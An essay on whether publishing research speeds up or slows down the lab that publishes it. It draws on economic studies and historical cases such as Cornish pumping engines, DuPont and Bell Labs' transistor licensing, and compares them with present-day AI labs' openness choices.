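# Does Publishing Research Speed Up or Slow Down the Lab That Publishes It?

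## What would it mean for publishing to speed a lab up?

Companies that do research have long made part of it public. The European Commission working paper *Do firms publish?* (2018) covers 2,500 firms in 20 industrial sectors, and 84% of them contributed to at least one scientific publication between 2011 and 2015. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have also published readily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code.

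When a lab publishes, its competitors can read research they did not pay for. Economists call this benefit to others a spillover, and a lab that publishes seems to create spillovers on purpose. But publishing may also bring the lab researchers, money, outside improvements to its methods and users for its tools. The lab speeds up if these gains let it progress faster than it would have without publishing; otherwise, the lab has mostly helped its competitors.

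### From an announcement to the weights

Publishing can mean very different things. Bostrom describes openness as having many dimensions, each with its own degrees, and notes that even the most open lab of his day could have been more open, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms. Five degrees of openness matter most in AI.

The least a lab can publish is an announcement. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a short video and a few benchmark scores, about four months before releasing it. Nobody could copy o3 from that, but rivals learned that such scores were within reach, which helps a manager decide where to spend next year's budget.

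A lab can also report its results at length and leave out the method. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contained roughly a hundred pages of test results and safety findings, but no details of the model's size, training data or training method. This has become common practice. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), the technical papers and "model cards" (short data sheets about a model) that firms release with their models typically contain too little information for anyone to replicate them.

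A full paper describes a method well enough for a competent outsider to reproduce it. The standard example is "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), by Google researchers, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Releasing code saves the outsider much of that work. In December 2026, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

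A lab can also publish a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without knowing how the lab made it. In October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion of them, on a public download site (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

A lab can release a model's weights and keep the training recipe, or publish the recipe and keep the weights, so releasing the weights is not simply the highest degree of openness. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, and uses "open weights" for those that anyone can merely download and run. By that standard, most well-known open models are open-weight only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives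 the example of Meta's Llama, which has a restrictive licence and comes with code for running the model but not for training it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full account of the training data that the formal definition of open source requires. So a lab may give away a working model and keep the algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train, which a rival would want for building the next one.

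### Why publishing does not give everything away

The economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, starts from cases where the inventor lost. The British firm EMI brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while followers took the profits. Teece's account of what decides such contests also explains why a firm can safely publish in some circumstances and not in others.

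A firm can protect an invention it has described in public by patenting it, which forbids others to use it. Teece thought patents useful for new chemicals and fairly simple mechanical devices, and weak for most other things. Rivals can often "invent around" a patent at modest cost, and patents are especially bad at protecting processes, or ways of making something. Patents probably give AI labs little protection, because a method for training a model is a process, and a rival can use it on its own computers where the patent holder won't see. Teece's own example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for solving planning problems.

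Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry and a paper does not convey, does more to keep the publishing lab ahead. Teece notes that it is hard to transfer unless those who have it can demonstrate it to others. Readers of a training paper learn which settings worked, but rarely which ones failed or how to recognize when a run is going wrong. Even when a paper leaves nothing out, Bostrom points out, copying and implementing an idea takes time, so the originator has something like a temporary monopoly.

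To profit from an idea, a firm also needs other things, called complementary assets. Teece lists marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support. Bostrom imagines a mining company that invents a way to extract ore it could not previously reach. Even if other mining companies copy the technique freely, the inventor still profits because it owns the ore. In AI, the complementary assets are computing power, data and customers. Philipp Hartmann's thesis, which combined case studies with a survey, proposes that data is such an asset, and that this partly explains why corporate AI research grew strongly while corporate science in general declined. These assets give a lab very little protection against a competitor with as many chips and users.

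Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge made elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that doing research builds it as a by-product. They drew on studies of individual learners, including one in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm therefore has a reason to do research even when its results leak, because the work makes it better at using other people's results. Absorptive capacity also affects who can use a published paper. A company with no AI researchers will get little from a paper on training methods, but another frontier lab (one that trains models at or near the highest current capability) is among the readers best equipped to use it.

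Firms rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can practise selective revealing, which means publishing some results and deliberately withholding others to gain from openness with as little harm as possible. *Cui Bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) defines it as the voluntary and irrevocable disclosure of something the firm could have kept to itself. The paper distinguishes revealing problems, as Intel and HP do when they publish open calls for research on questions they are stuck on, from revealing solutions, as IBM did when it opened 500 of its patents to open-source programmers in 2005. Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), a study of firms that adapt Linux for use inside devices, suggests that firms can manage the conflict between the benefits and drawbacks of openness if they reveal deliberately.

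DeepSeek's code release is a recent example. Zhong Xinlong of the Chinese research institute CCID told 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that the lab had opened the core code it uses in production, but not yet all the components of its full online service. The missing parts included the shared memory system that lets many machines reuse earlier calculations and the software that spreads users' requests across copies of the model. Outsiders get a good deal of hard-won engineering, but they cannot reproduce DeepSeek's service from the release alone.

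### What firms hope to get

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of company publishing and sorted the motives into five groups. The percentages give the share of studies that discuss each group.

1. Access to outside knowledge and resources (35.4%). Academic scientists share data and unpublished findings more readily with company researchers who publish too, and a paper may lead outsiders to work on a problem that matters to the firm.
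2. Attracting and keeping researchers (33.5%). Papers build a scientist's reputation, and some scientists accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish.
3. Reputation (26.8%). Acceptance by a good journal vouches for the firm's competence to investors, funders and possible partners.
4. Strategy over intellectual property (20.7%). Once a result is public, it counts as existing knowledge and a rival can no longer patent it.
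5. Sales (17.1%). Papers advertise a product to expert buyers, and in the drug industry they help to win regulators' approval.

The percentages reflect what scholars chose to write about, so a motive that is hard to study may be stronger than it looks. Another 42.1% of the studies mention no motive. The list may also not fully apply to AI, since more than two thirds of the firm-level studies covered a single industry, usually one with heavy research spending such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals.

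These motives affect speed in different ways. Outside knowledge and better researchers can make the research go faster. Reputation and sales bring in money, which buys progress fairly directly in AI because it pays for computing power. Publishing to block patents is aimed at competitors. Rotolo and colleagues describe models in which a firm that is behind in a patent race publishes what it has, so that the leader must achieve more to have something new enough to patent. This can backfire if the leader learns something useful from the publication. In other models, the leader publishes to persuade the firm behind that the race is not worth continuing. A firm might do either without speeding up its own research.

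### Own speed and lead

A publishing lab's own speed is easily confused with its lead. Its own speed is how fast it makes progress, whatever its rivals do, and its lead is how many months of progress it is ahead of its nearest rival.

People have tried to measure leads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated the usual gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both measures compare groups of models, so a particular lab's lead over its nearest rival may be much smaller.

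Publishing can speed a lab up and still shrink its lead. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its only serious rival, and that without publishing each would make 12 months of progress in a year. If the lab publishes, outside ideas and better recruits make it 5% faster, but reading the papers makes its rival 15% faster.

| Months of progress | Lab keeps its work secret | Lab publishes |
|---|---|---|
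| Lab's progress in the year | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Rival's progress in the year | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Lead at the end of the year | 12.0 | 10.8 |

A lab can speed up by publishing and still lose ground to a rival. If publishing speeds the lab up by a fraction *a* and the rival by a fraction *b*, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* + *T*(*a* − *b*) after *T* months. The lead grows only if the lab gains more from its own publishing than its rival does. This is hard to achieve, because the lab already knew what was in its papers and gains only from what publishing them brings back, while the rival also gains from their contents.

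The rival's 15% speedup should shrink as it closes the gap, because it will have fewer of the lab's findings left to learn from. The calculation therefore shouldn't be extended for ten years, when the lead would reach zero. The lead is also shorter in calendar time than in months of progress. At its new pace, the rival would need only about 9.4 months to make the 10.8 months of progress that separate it from the lab's present position.

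Publishing could also leave a lab slower but further ahead, if writing papers and cleaning up code slowed it slightly while the disclosure discouraged a rival from competing in that area at all. Nor do rivals always gain more than the lab that publishes. In *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth simulated firms searching for better designs, with some firms revealing what they had found. The better imitators were at copying, and at predicting what a copied idea would do for them, the more likely they were to overtake the firm that revealed. In some scenarios, though, revealing was strictly beneficial, and the benefit depended on volunteers outside the firm who worked on improving its products.

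The speed of the whole field is a third quantity, and much of the argument over openness in AI is about it. In the example, the field moves faster because both labs do. Bostrom thought it plausible that a single lab's decision to be more open about basic research would speed up technical progress generally. He took no position on whether a rule pushing every lab towards openness would do the same, because it might also remove some of the profits that pay for research. The field can speed up even if the publishing lab gains nothing.

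### The missing comparison

The effect is hard to measure because nobody observes the same lab both publishing and not publishing. The 5% in the example is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and the data include only what happened.

Comparing labs that publish much with labs that publish little does not show whether publishing speeds a lab up. Rotolo and colleagues report many studies in which firms that publish more also have more frequently cited patents and higher stock-market valuations, but these are correlations. Suppose one lab publishes 100 papers a year and improves its products twice as fast as another that publishes ten. Publishing may have helped, or the first lab may employ more good researchers, who produce both the papers and the products. In that case, publishing could even be slowing the lab down a little without anyone noticing.

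Labs also choose what to publish, which distorts the evidence in a different way. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that, across five AI conferences, the share of experimental papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, while the documentation in the remaining industry papers has improved. One possible explanation it gives is that firms now share code and data that no longer give them an edge. If so, a study of published papers would find that publishing does a lab very little harm, but it would provide almost no evidence about how much harm the lab would have suffered by publishing the papers it kept back.

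Good evidence would need a change in publishing that the lab did not choose for reasons connected with its own prospects. A court might order a company to open its patents, or a buyer might impose its rules on a lab that had been doing well under its old ones. Researchers could then compare that lab, before and after the change, with similar labs that were unaffected. They would also have to follow its rivals, since studying the lab alone can at best measure its own speed. A short study would tend to make secrecy look good, because a competitor can use a paper within weeks, while follow-on research (work by outsiders that builds on it) may take years to benefit the lab.

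Weaker evidence is still useful. If outsiders improve a published method and the lab then adopts the improvement, the lab gained something from publishing, though the size of that gain relative to the losses remains unknown. Statements by a lab's managers deserve more caution, because a company that wants to hire scientists has a strong incentive to praise openness.

In principle, a lab could test this by randomly choosing whether to publish each finished paper now or in a year. But this would answer only part of the question, because it would measure the effect of one paper more or less at a lab already known to be open. Many of the supposed benefits of publishing, above all recruiting, depend on the lab's overall reputation.

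## What does industrial history show about firms that shared their research?

Firms have shared research with their competitors since at least the early nineteenth century, and historians know a good deal about why some started and why some stopped. None of these cases was an experiment, but a few come fairly close because a company or a whole district changed its sharing practices at a known date and someone kept figures from before and after. What protected the firm also matters. A company with a monopoly, a strong patent or rivals who sell something else can give away knowledge that would ruin a company without such protection.

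### Cornish pumping engines

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded constantly, and their owners pumped them dry with steam engines. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so the owners judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot on one bushel of coal. Engines of the type Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712 reached a duty of about 10 million at best. James Watt patented a better design in 1769, and his engines eventually reached 26 million.

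Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how the Cornish came to resent their arrangement with Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, who charged each mine a third of the money it saved on fuel. The partners also refused to license their engine design to local engineers who had improvements to try, such as Jonathan Hornblower, who developed a new kind of engine in 1781. Some mine owners installed unlicensed engines and challenged the patent, but the partners won in court in 1799. When the patent ran out the next year, the Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt.

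For a decade the owners enjoyed the saving and neglected their engines. Then, in 1811, a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on the pumping engines at work in the county, listing each engine's main features, operating procedures and duty. They wanted good practice to spread quickly and the engineers to compete. Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, compiled the reports, and his family kept *Lean's Engine Reporter* going until 1904. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of what became the Cornish type. He did not patent it, and other engineers copied it freely.

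William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the engines in 1844, estimated that since 1821 their average duty had risen from 28 million to above 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. He found it difficult to say who had made which improvement, since most were small.

Nuvolari argues that sharing worked so well partly because nobody yet had a sound theory of how a steam engine turns heat into work. Engineers could only improve on existing engines by studying them and changing something. An engineer could learn little from one mine's results, because boilers, steam pressure and pumps all affected the duty. With figures for the whole county, he could see which designs did well, push one of their features a little further and find out from later reports whether the change had worked.

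It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the *Reporter*. Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time, a boom in copper mining paid for many new engines, and the years of neglect before 1811 make the later gains look larger. Progress slowed when the copper industry declined after the 1850s. The *Reporter* was probably responsible for a good part of the improvement, though less than it appears from a graph of duty against time.

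The mine owners could share because they hardly competed with one another. Investors typically bought shares in several mines, so they cared about the profits of the whole district, and more efficient pumping also raised the value of Cornish ore deposits. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so the engineers did compete for commissions, and a good figure in the *Reporter* advertised their work. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, according to Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*. Mine owners disliked patented engines so much that most waited for the patent on a promising design by Arthur Woolf to expire in 1818 before installing it.

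Engineers elsewhere in Britain could read the Cornish figures but benefited little from them for decades. Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire's engineering practice, called the results "gross exaggerations" in 1839. G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, which the best Cornish engines had already passed. Coal was also cheaper in the textile districts, so factory owners there had less reason to save fuel. Manchester's steam users set up an association in 1855 with Lean's reports as a model, but it identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named, and only a small portion of steam users joined.

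Like the Cornish engineers, AI engineers learn much of what works by trying things and comparing results. AI labs also publish benchmark scores, which resemble the duty figures, though usually without the design details that Lean printed beside them. But the Cornish mines sold copper and tin, while AI labs sell AI models, often to the same customers. The labs' investors overlap (Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic), but the people who decide what a lab publishes mostly have wealth that depends on that lab.

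### DuPont's "Purity Hall"

In the late 1920s Charles Stine, who ran chemical research at the American company DuPont, persuaded its board to set aside $250,000 for pure research. According to *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith's history of research at the company, Stine argued that the work would bring DuPont prestige, make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates, and let it trade its results for information about research at other institutions. He thought practical uses might follow as well. All of these benefits except the last depended on outsiders knowing about the research.

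DuPont's chemists nicknamed the new laboratory "Purity Hall". According to Distillations' *Nylon A Revolution in Textiles*, hiring for it was harder than Stine expected because academic scientists doubted that a company would let them do pure research. After a year he recruited Wallace Carothers, a young lecturer at Harvard, by offering ample funding and staff. Carothers studied very large molecules and published extensively on how to build them. His group also made the first synthetic polyester fibres, which melted at too low a temperature for clothing.

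As the Depression deepened, DuPont wanted a return on its money. Carothers's boss told him to find a practical fibre, which broke the company's original promise of complete research freedom, according to *The iPhone of 1939 Helped Liberate Europe and Women*. Early in 1934 Carothers gave up pure research and went back to a family of materials he had dropped, which led to nylon. DuPont handled nylon differently from the earlier work, announcing it only in 1938, when it had patents.

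DuPont clearly gained from its open period. Without the promise of academic freedom it might not have hired Carothers, and without him it would probably not have had nylon so early. Other companies gained too. In 1941 two British chemists, John Whinfield and James Dickson, took up Carothers's work on polyesters, changed one of the ingredients and obtained a fibre that did not melt too easily. DuPont later bought the American rights to the fibre and sold it as Dacron. This can be counted as a loss, since DuPont paid for something its own research had nearly reached, or as a return on publishing, since its chemists had set polyester aside and might not have come back to it for years.

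Patents made it fairly safe for DuPont to let its scientists publish. A new chemical, as Teece observed, is one of the few things a patent protects well, so DuPont could patent a molecule before its scientists wrote about it. An AI lab that publishes a better way to train a model has no comparable protection. But its promise of freedom to publish could lapse as easily as DuPont's did. DuPont tightened its policy mainly because money was short, and there is little sign that leaks had hurt it. A scientist who joins a company for the freedom to publish has to guess how long the company can afford it.

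### Bell Labs and the transistor

Bell Labs was the research arm of American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which also owned the manufacturer Western Electric and most local telephone companies in the United States. Together they made up the Bell System. In 1947, three Bell physicists built the first working transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current. Bell applied for patents in June 1948 and announced the invention on 1 July.

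Bell released the rest in stages. In September 1951, some 300 scientists and engineers, mostly interested in military uses, attended a symposium at Bell Labs. They left with a good sense of what transistors could do but little idea of how to build one, according to PBS's *Sharing the Technology*. To learn more, a company had to buy a licence and pay $25,000 in advance against future royalties. In April 1952, over 100 people from about 40 companies attended a second symposium, which lasted nine days and included a visit to a Western Electric factory. *Crystal Fire #7* (2019) notes that only then did Bell reveal how to make transistors, including a powerful new method of purifying germanium, the material used in early transistors. Bell also published the lessons as books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

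Bell had two motives for sharing the transistor. The government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and its managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices for licences. Some of its engineers also expected to benefit from other people's work. Jack Morton, who led transistor development, argued that advances made elsewhere could help Bell, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. This is the claim that publishing speeds up the lab that publishes. But some of the evidence for it comes from internal memos that Bell staff wrote ten years later, when the transistor had already succeeded.

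Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, matched each of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations up to 1952. They then counted how often later patents by other firms cited each group. After the 1952 symposium, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group.

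Firms that had sent people to a symposium increased their citations the most, to several times the normal level, but most of the extra citations came from firms that had not attended, because there were far more of them. Citations did not rise again when Bell's royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access and instruction seem to have mattered more than price. Nagler and colleagues could match only 72 patents, and they concede that nothing else from the period really compares with the transistor. They also cannot tell whether the later inventions would have come anyway after a few more years.

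Outsiders used what they got from Bell to make important inventions and products. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, got his start with transistors on Bell's course. Sony was a struggling young company when it took a licence, and its 1957 pocket radio sold over 1.5 million units.

It is much less clear whether Bell's own research went any faster. Bell's citations to its own transistor patents hardly changed after 1952. It kept inventing, and in 1959 two of its researchers produced the type of transistor that is now the most widely manufactured device in history. But it also lost some of its best people. Gordon Teal left for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, started his own firm in 1956. Patent citations would miss the gain Morton had in mind, a supply of better and cheaper transistors for the telephone network. Bell very likely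 got some of that gain, but no one has estimated how much.

The antitrust case ended in January 1956 with a settlement, or consent decree. Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties, 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all the unexpired patents in the United States. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree is the nearest thing in this history to the outside shock that a good test needs, since Bell did not pick the patents it opened by judging which it could spare. (It had, admittedly, proposed compulsory licensing itself to avoid a break-up.)

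Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the same matching method on this larger set. Citations by other companies rose by 17% between 1955 and 1960. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with Bell, did not cite the patents more than before. If general progress in electronics had caused the increase, their citations should have risen too.

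Bell itself built on its own patents slightly less. Its yearly citations to them fell by 0.006 per patent, while those from other companies rose by 0.020. Because Bell had not cited its own patents very often before, this was a fall of nearly a third, calculated the way Watzinger and colleagues calculate their 17%. The ban on other businesses could explain the fall without any effect from the licensing, because it left Bell little reason to develop its inventions in fields it could not enter. Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications and kept growing. The staff of Bell Labs doubled from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, and Bell's total output of patents stayed only a little below what would be expected from its earlier share. Giving away the patents did not visibly cripple the laboratory, and there is no sign that it sped up the laboratory's work.

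Few companies have been as well placed as AT&T to share their research. AT&T controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones, and its telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. They refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use every AT&T patent for free and still have no one to sell to, which is presumably why Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment. All the growth was in industries where AT&T did not compete. Regulation also let AT&T earn a return on its investment, which left it little reason to cut research.

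Google was in a somewhat similar position in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer. It earned most of its money from search advertising, and a paper about machine translation did not seem to threaten that. But while Bell's monopoly over telephone lines did not depend on who understood transistors, nothing prevented another company from using the transformer to build a product that competes with search, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

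Bell could also explain an invention fully and still control who used it and at what price, at least until 1956. The firms that came to Murray Hill needed both permission and instruction. For most methods of training AI models, a competent reader needs only instruction.

### Drug companies that promoted scientists for publishing

*Measuring Competence?* (1994), by the economists Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn, is the best-known attempt to link a company's attitude to publishing with the productivity of its research. They obtained internal records of spending and results for individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. They also interviewed people at the companies and scored each company, on a five-point scale, for how far it promoted scientists on their standing in the wider scientific community, which depends heavily on papers. They measured output by counting important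 patents, meaning those that a company had obtained in at least two of the three main markets, the United States, Europe and Japan. Companies with higher scores tended to produce more of these patents for what they spent.

Four years later, in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson also measured coauthorship between company scientists and publicly funded researchers. Companies with pro-publication rules coauthored more, and companies that coauthored more did better at discovering drugs. A later study of British biotechnology firms, summarised in *Do firms publish?*, also found that firms whose researchers wrote papers with academics brought more new drugs into development, and more radical ones.

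These correlations have several possible explanations. The companies chose their own promotion rules, so a research director with good scientific judgement might both reward publication and pick better projects, and the projects alone could account for the patents. Excellent scientists can also insist on the right to publish, so a company that already has them will look open. The people Henderson and Cockburn interviewed knew which companies had done well, which may have affected how they remembered the old policies.

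We can also learn little from these measures about the effect of disclosure itself. A scientist who must publish to win promotion has to read the literature, go to conferences and keep up with university colleagues. The company may benefit from this even if none of its own papers prompts a useful reply. We would expect this from Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use knowledge from elsewhere. On this reading, a company publishes to gain access to outside knowledge, and how much it benefits depends on how much there is to learn.

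Drug companies in the late twentieth century had a great deal to learn from outside research, because universities and public institutes did much of the underlying biology. In AI, however, important breakthroughs now come from industrial laboratories rather than academic ones, the economist Frank Neffke told the Harvard Gazette in *Industrial research labs powered the golden age of U.S. innovation*. University researchers still produce ideas that AI labs use, but a lab with the best models and the most computing power today probably has less to learn from them than a drug company had to learn from molecular biologists.

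Drug companies also risk less by publishing than AI labs do. A patent on a molecule is hard to get around, and a rival that learns something from a paper still faces years of clinical trials before it can sell anything. An AI lab can use a competitor's published method in its next training run.

### The retreat since 1980

Since about 1980, large companies have contributed less and less to science, at least relative to their research spending. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found in 2018 that American firms published about 20% fewer papers per decade between 1980 and 2006, after controlling for research spending and other characteristics. Another study found that the share of the world's scientific papers with an author from industry more than halved between 1980 and 2014. Krieger, Pellens and colleagues review this literature in *Are Firms Withdrawing From Basic Research?*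 (2020) and point out that the findings depend a good deal on what researchers count.

In absolute numbers, companies often publish as much as ever. The 2,500 firms in *Do firms publish?* increased their output of papers by 2.3% a year between 2011 and 2015, though science as a whole grew faster. Krieger and colleagues matched a large database of scientific articles with a register of nearly all German firms, which gave them 1,584 publishing companies for the years 2008 to 2016. The total number of papers stayed flat, but fewer companies were publishing, especially in high-tech industries. A growing share of the papers appeared in basic research journals, and more had university co-authors.

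The German study leaves out conference proceedings because they often list only the author who presented the work. That is reasonable for chemistry or medicine, but AI researchers publish many of their most important papers at conferences, so we can learn little about AI from the study.

Economists disagree about the cause of the decline. Arora and his co-authors think that science has become less valuable to firms, or that research has become more expensive for what it yields. Many firms now leave basic research to universities and concentrate on development, which would also explain the growing number of joint papers. Other economists suspect that firms are keeping more of their findings secret. Arora and his co-authors doubt this, because the firms they studied withdrew most from high-impact science, which Arora's team takes to be mainly basic research. Firms hiding findings from competitors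 would probably hold back commercially valuable applied ones first.

The reasoning is sound for industries in which basic and applied work are easy to tell apart, but in AI they often aren't. A new network design can be a scientific contribution and a commercial advantage at the same time, so a lab that wanted to protect its products would have to withhold some of its most fundamental papers.

A firm's publication count can also fall without the firm doing less science. IBM's count declined from 1989 onwards, and a case study that Krieger and colleagues cite attributes this to a change in how the company rewarded its inventors.

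For a long time, corporate AI papers multiplied while companies in other industries were withdrawing from publishing research, and Google and Facebook built laboratories that people compared with Bell Labs. Industry's share of AI conference papers later fell, but the usual explanations for corporate retreat do not fit that fall very well. A chemical company that stops publishing may have closed its central laboratory or handed the work to a university. The leading AI companies are spending more on research than ever and doing most of it themselves, so if they publish less, they are probably keeping more of it secret.

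## Does publishing help a lab attract researchers and money?

If the leading AI companies are keeping more of their research secret, they may be finding it harder to attract researchers and money. Scientists learn in their training that a discovery counts once it is published, and many still want to publish after they leave university. A company that forbids it may have to pay them more or do without some of them. It may also struggle to convince investors that its research is good. Losing researchers or funding would slow a lab down, since AI research depends on skilled people and on money for computing power.

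### What scientists give up in order to publish

How much pay scientists would give up to publish is hard to measure, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish. Suppose a gifted biologist turns down $125,000 from a company that forbids publishing and takes $100,000 from one that allows it, while an ordinary biologist takes a job at the first company for $80,000. The gifted biologist gave up $25,000 to publish, but if we compared only their salaries, publishing would appear to raise pay.

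In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the economist Scott Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same person, so that all the employers were bidding for the same abilities. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. Sixty-six of them had received more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether the biologist could continue projects begun as a postdoc.

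When Stern compared all the offers without accounting for who received them, employers with a scientific orientation seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. When he compared the offers each person received, those employers paid less. Williams puts the difference at about 20%, but the estimate, −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, is closer to 17%. The result was much the same when Stern left out offers from universities.

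The sample is small and covers a single field. Some offers may also not have been serious, though accepted and rejected offers looked alike and an offer legally commits the employer. A more serious problem is that employers that let people publish also tended to let them continue their own projects, and jobs with a free choice of projects paid less too. Part of the 20% pay gap may therefore reflect the freedom to choose projects. A lab that stopped its researchers from publishing but let them choose their own projects might lose less than the figure suggests.

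Nor can we read off from the discount whether publishing makes a company's research better. Stern allowed for two effects. Scientists may have a taste for open science, which lowers the pay they will accept, and open science may make them more productive, which raises their pay if they can bargain for a share of the gain. In his model, the pay of a researcher of ability γ at an open firm differs from her pay at a closed one by

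γ(φβ − α)

Here β is how much more her ability earns for an open firm, φ is the share of that gain she captures, and α is the value she puts on openness. Pay falls whenever α is larger than φβ, so a 20% discount could occur whether publishing speeds up the firm's research a great deal or not at all. Williams adds that scientists may value openness for reasons other than a love of science. For example, a scientist may accept less money now to build a record of papers that later employers can see.

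Scientists also vary widely around the average in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach measured such preferences by asking 1,400 life scientists for the lowest salary at which they would take an industrial job, varying the opportunities to publish while holding everything else about the job constant.

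A company can apparently keep its research secret without paying much extra if it hires people who don't mind. But the extra pay required rises with ability. Students who considered themselves very able, and students at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected high pay in any case. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concludes that able scientists are no cheaper than others if the firm lets them publish, and more expensive if it doesn't. On this evidence, allowing publication saves a firm little on its ordinary staff but lets it avoid paying a premium for its most able researchers.

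Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which is based on what students said they would do and, in part, on how able the students thought they were. It also fits poorly with recent AI labs, some of which have hired outstanding researchers without disclosing how they train their models.

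### The bargain between the scientist and the firm

*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models publication as something a scientist and a firm negotiate along with salary. The scientist wants both money and the recognition that comes from publishing. The firm wants profit, and disclosing more makes a competitor more likely to enter its market. In the model, the two sides choose the amount of disclosure that maximizes their combined gain, then use the salary to divide that gain.

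Suppose a project will earn the firm $10 million if no competitor appears and $4 million if one does, and that publishing raises the chance of a competitor from 20% to 30%. Publishing then costs the firm $600,000 on average. If the paper is worth $1 million to the scientist, the two sides should agree to publish, and with equal bargaining power the scientist's pay falls by $800,000, which leaves each side $200,000 better off. If the project were worth ten times as much, publishing would cost the firm $6 million while the paper would still be worth $1 million to the scientist, so the firm would pay the scientist not to publish.

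Something like this may have happened in AI. When research on language models earned little, labs lost almost nothing by letting their staff publish. Once the same research went into products with enormous sales, each paper cost the lab more, while scientists presumably enjoyed publishing no more than before.

A firm with a good patent has less to fear from a competitor who reads its paper, and if the patent already describes the invention, the paper gives away little more. Gans and colleagues use this to explain why open science is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. That pattern is otherwise puzzling, because firms that published mainly to save on salaries should do so most where patents are weak and they have less to lose by giving up formal protection. AI labs can seldom patent a training method effectively, so by Gans and colleagues' reasoning they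 should be among the first to stop publishing when the stakes rise.

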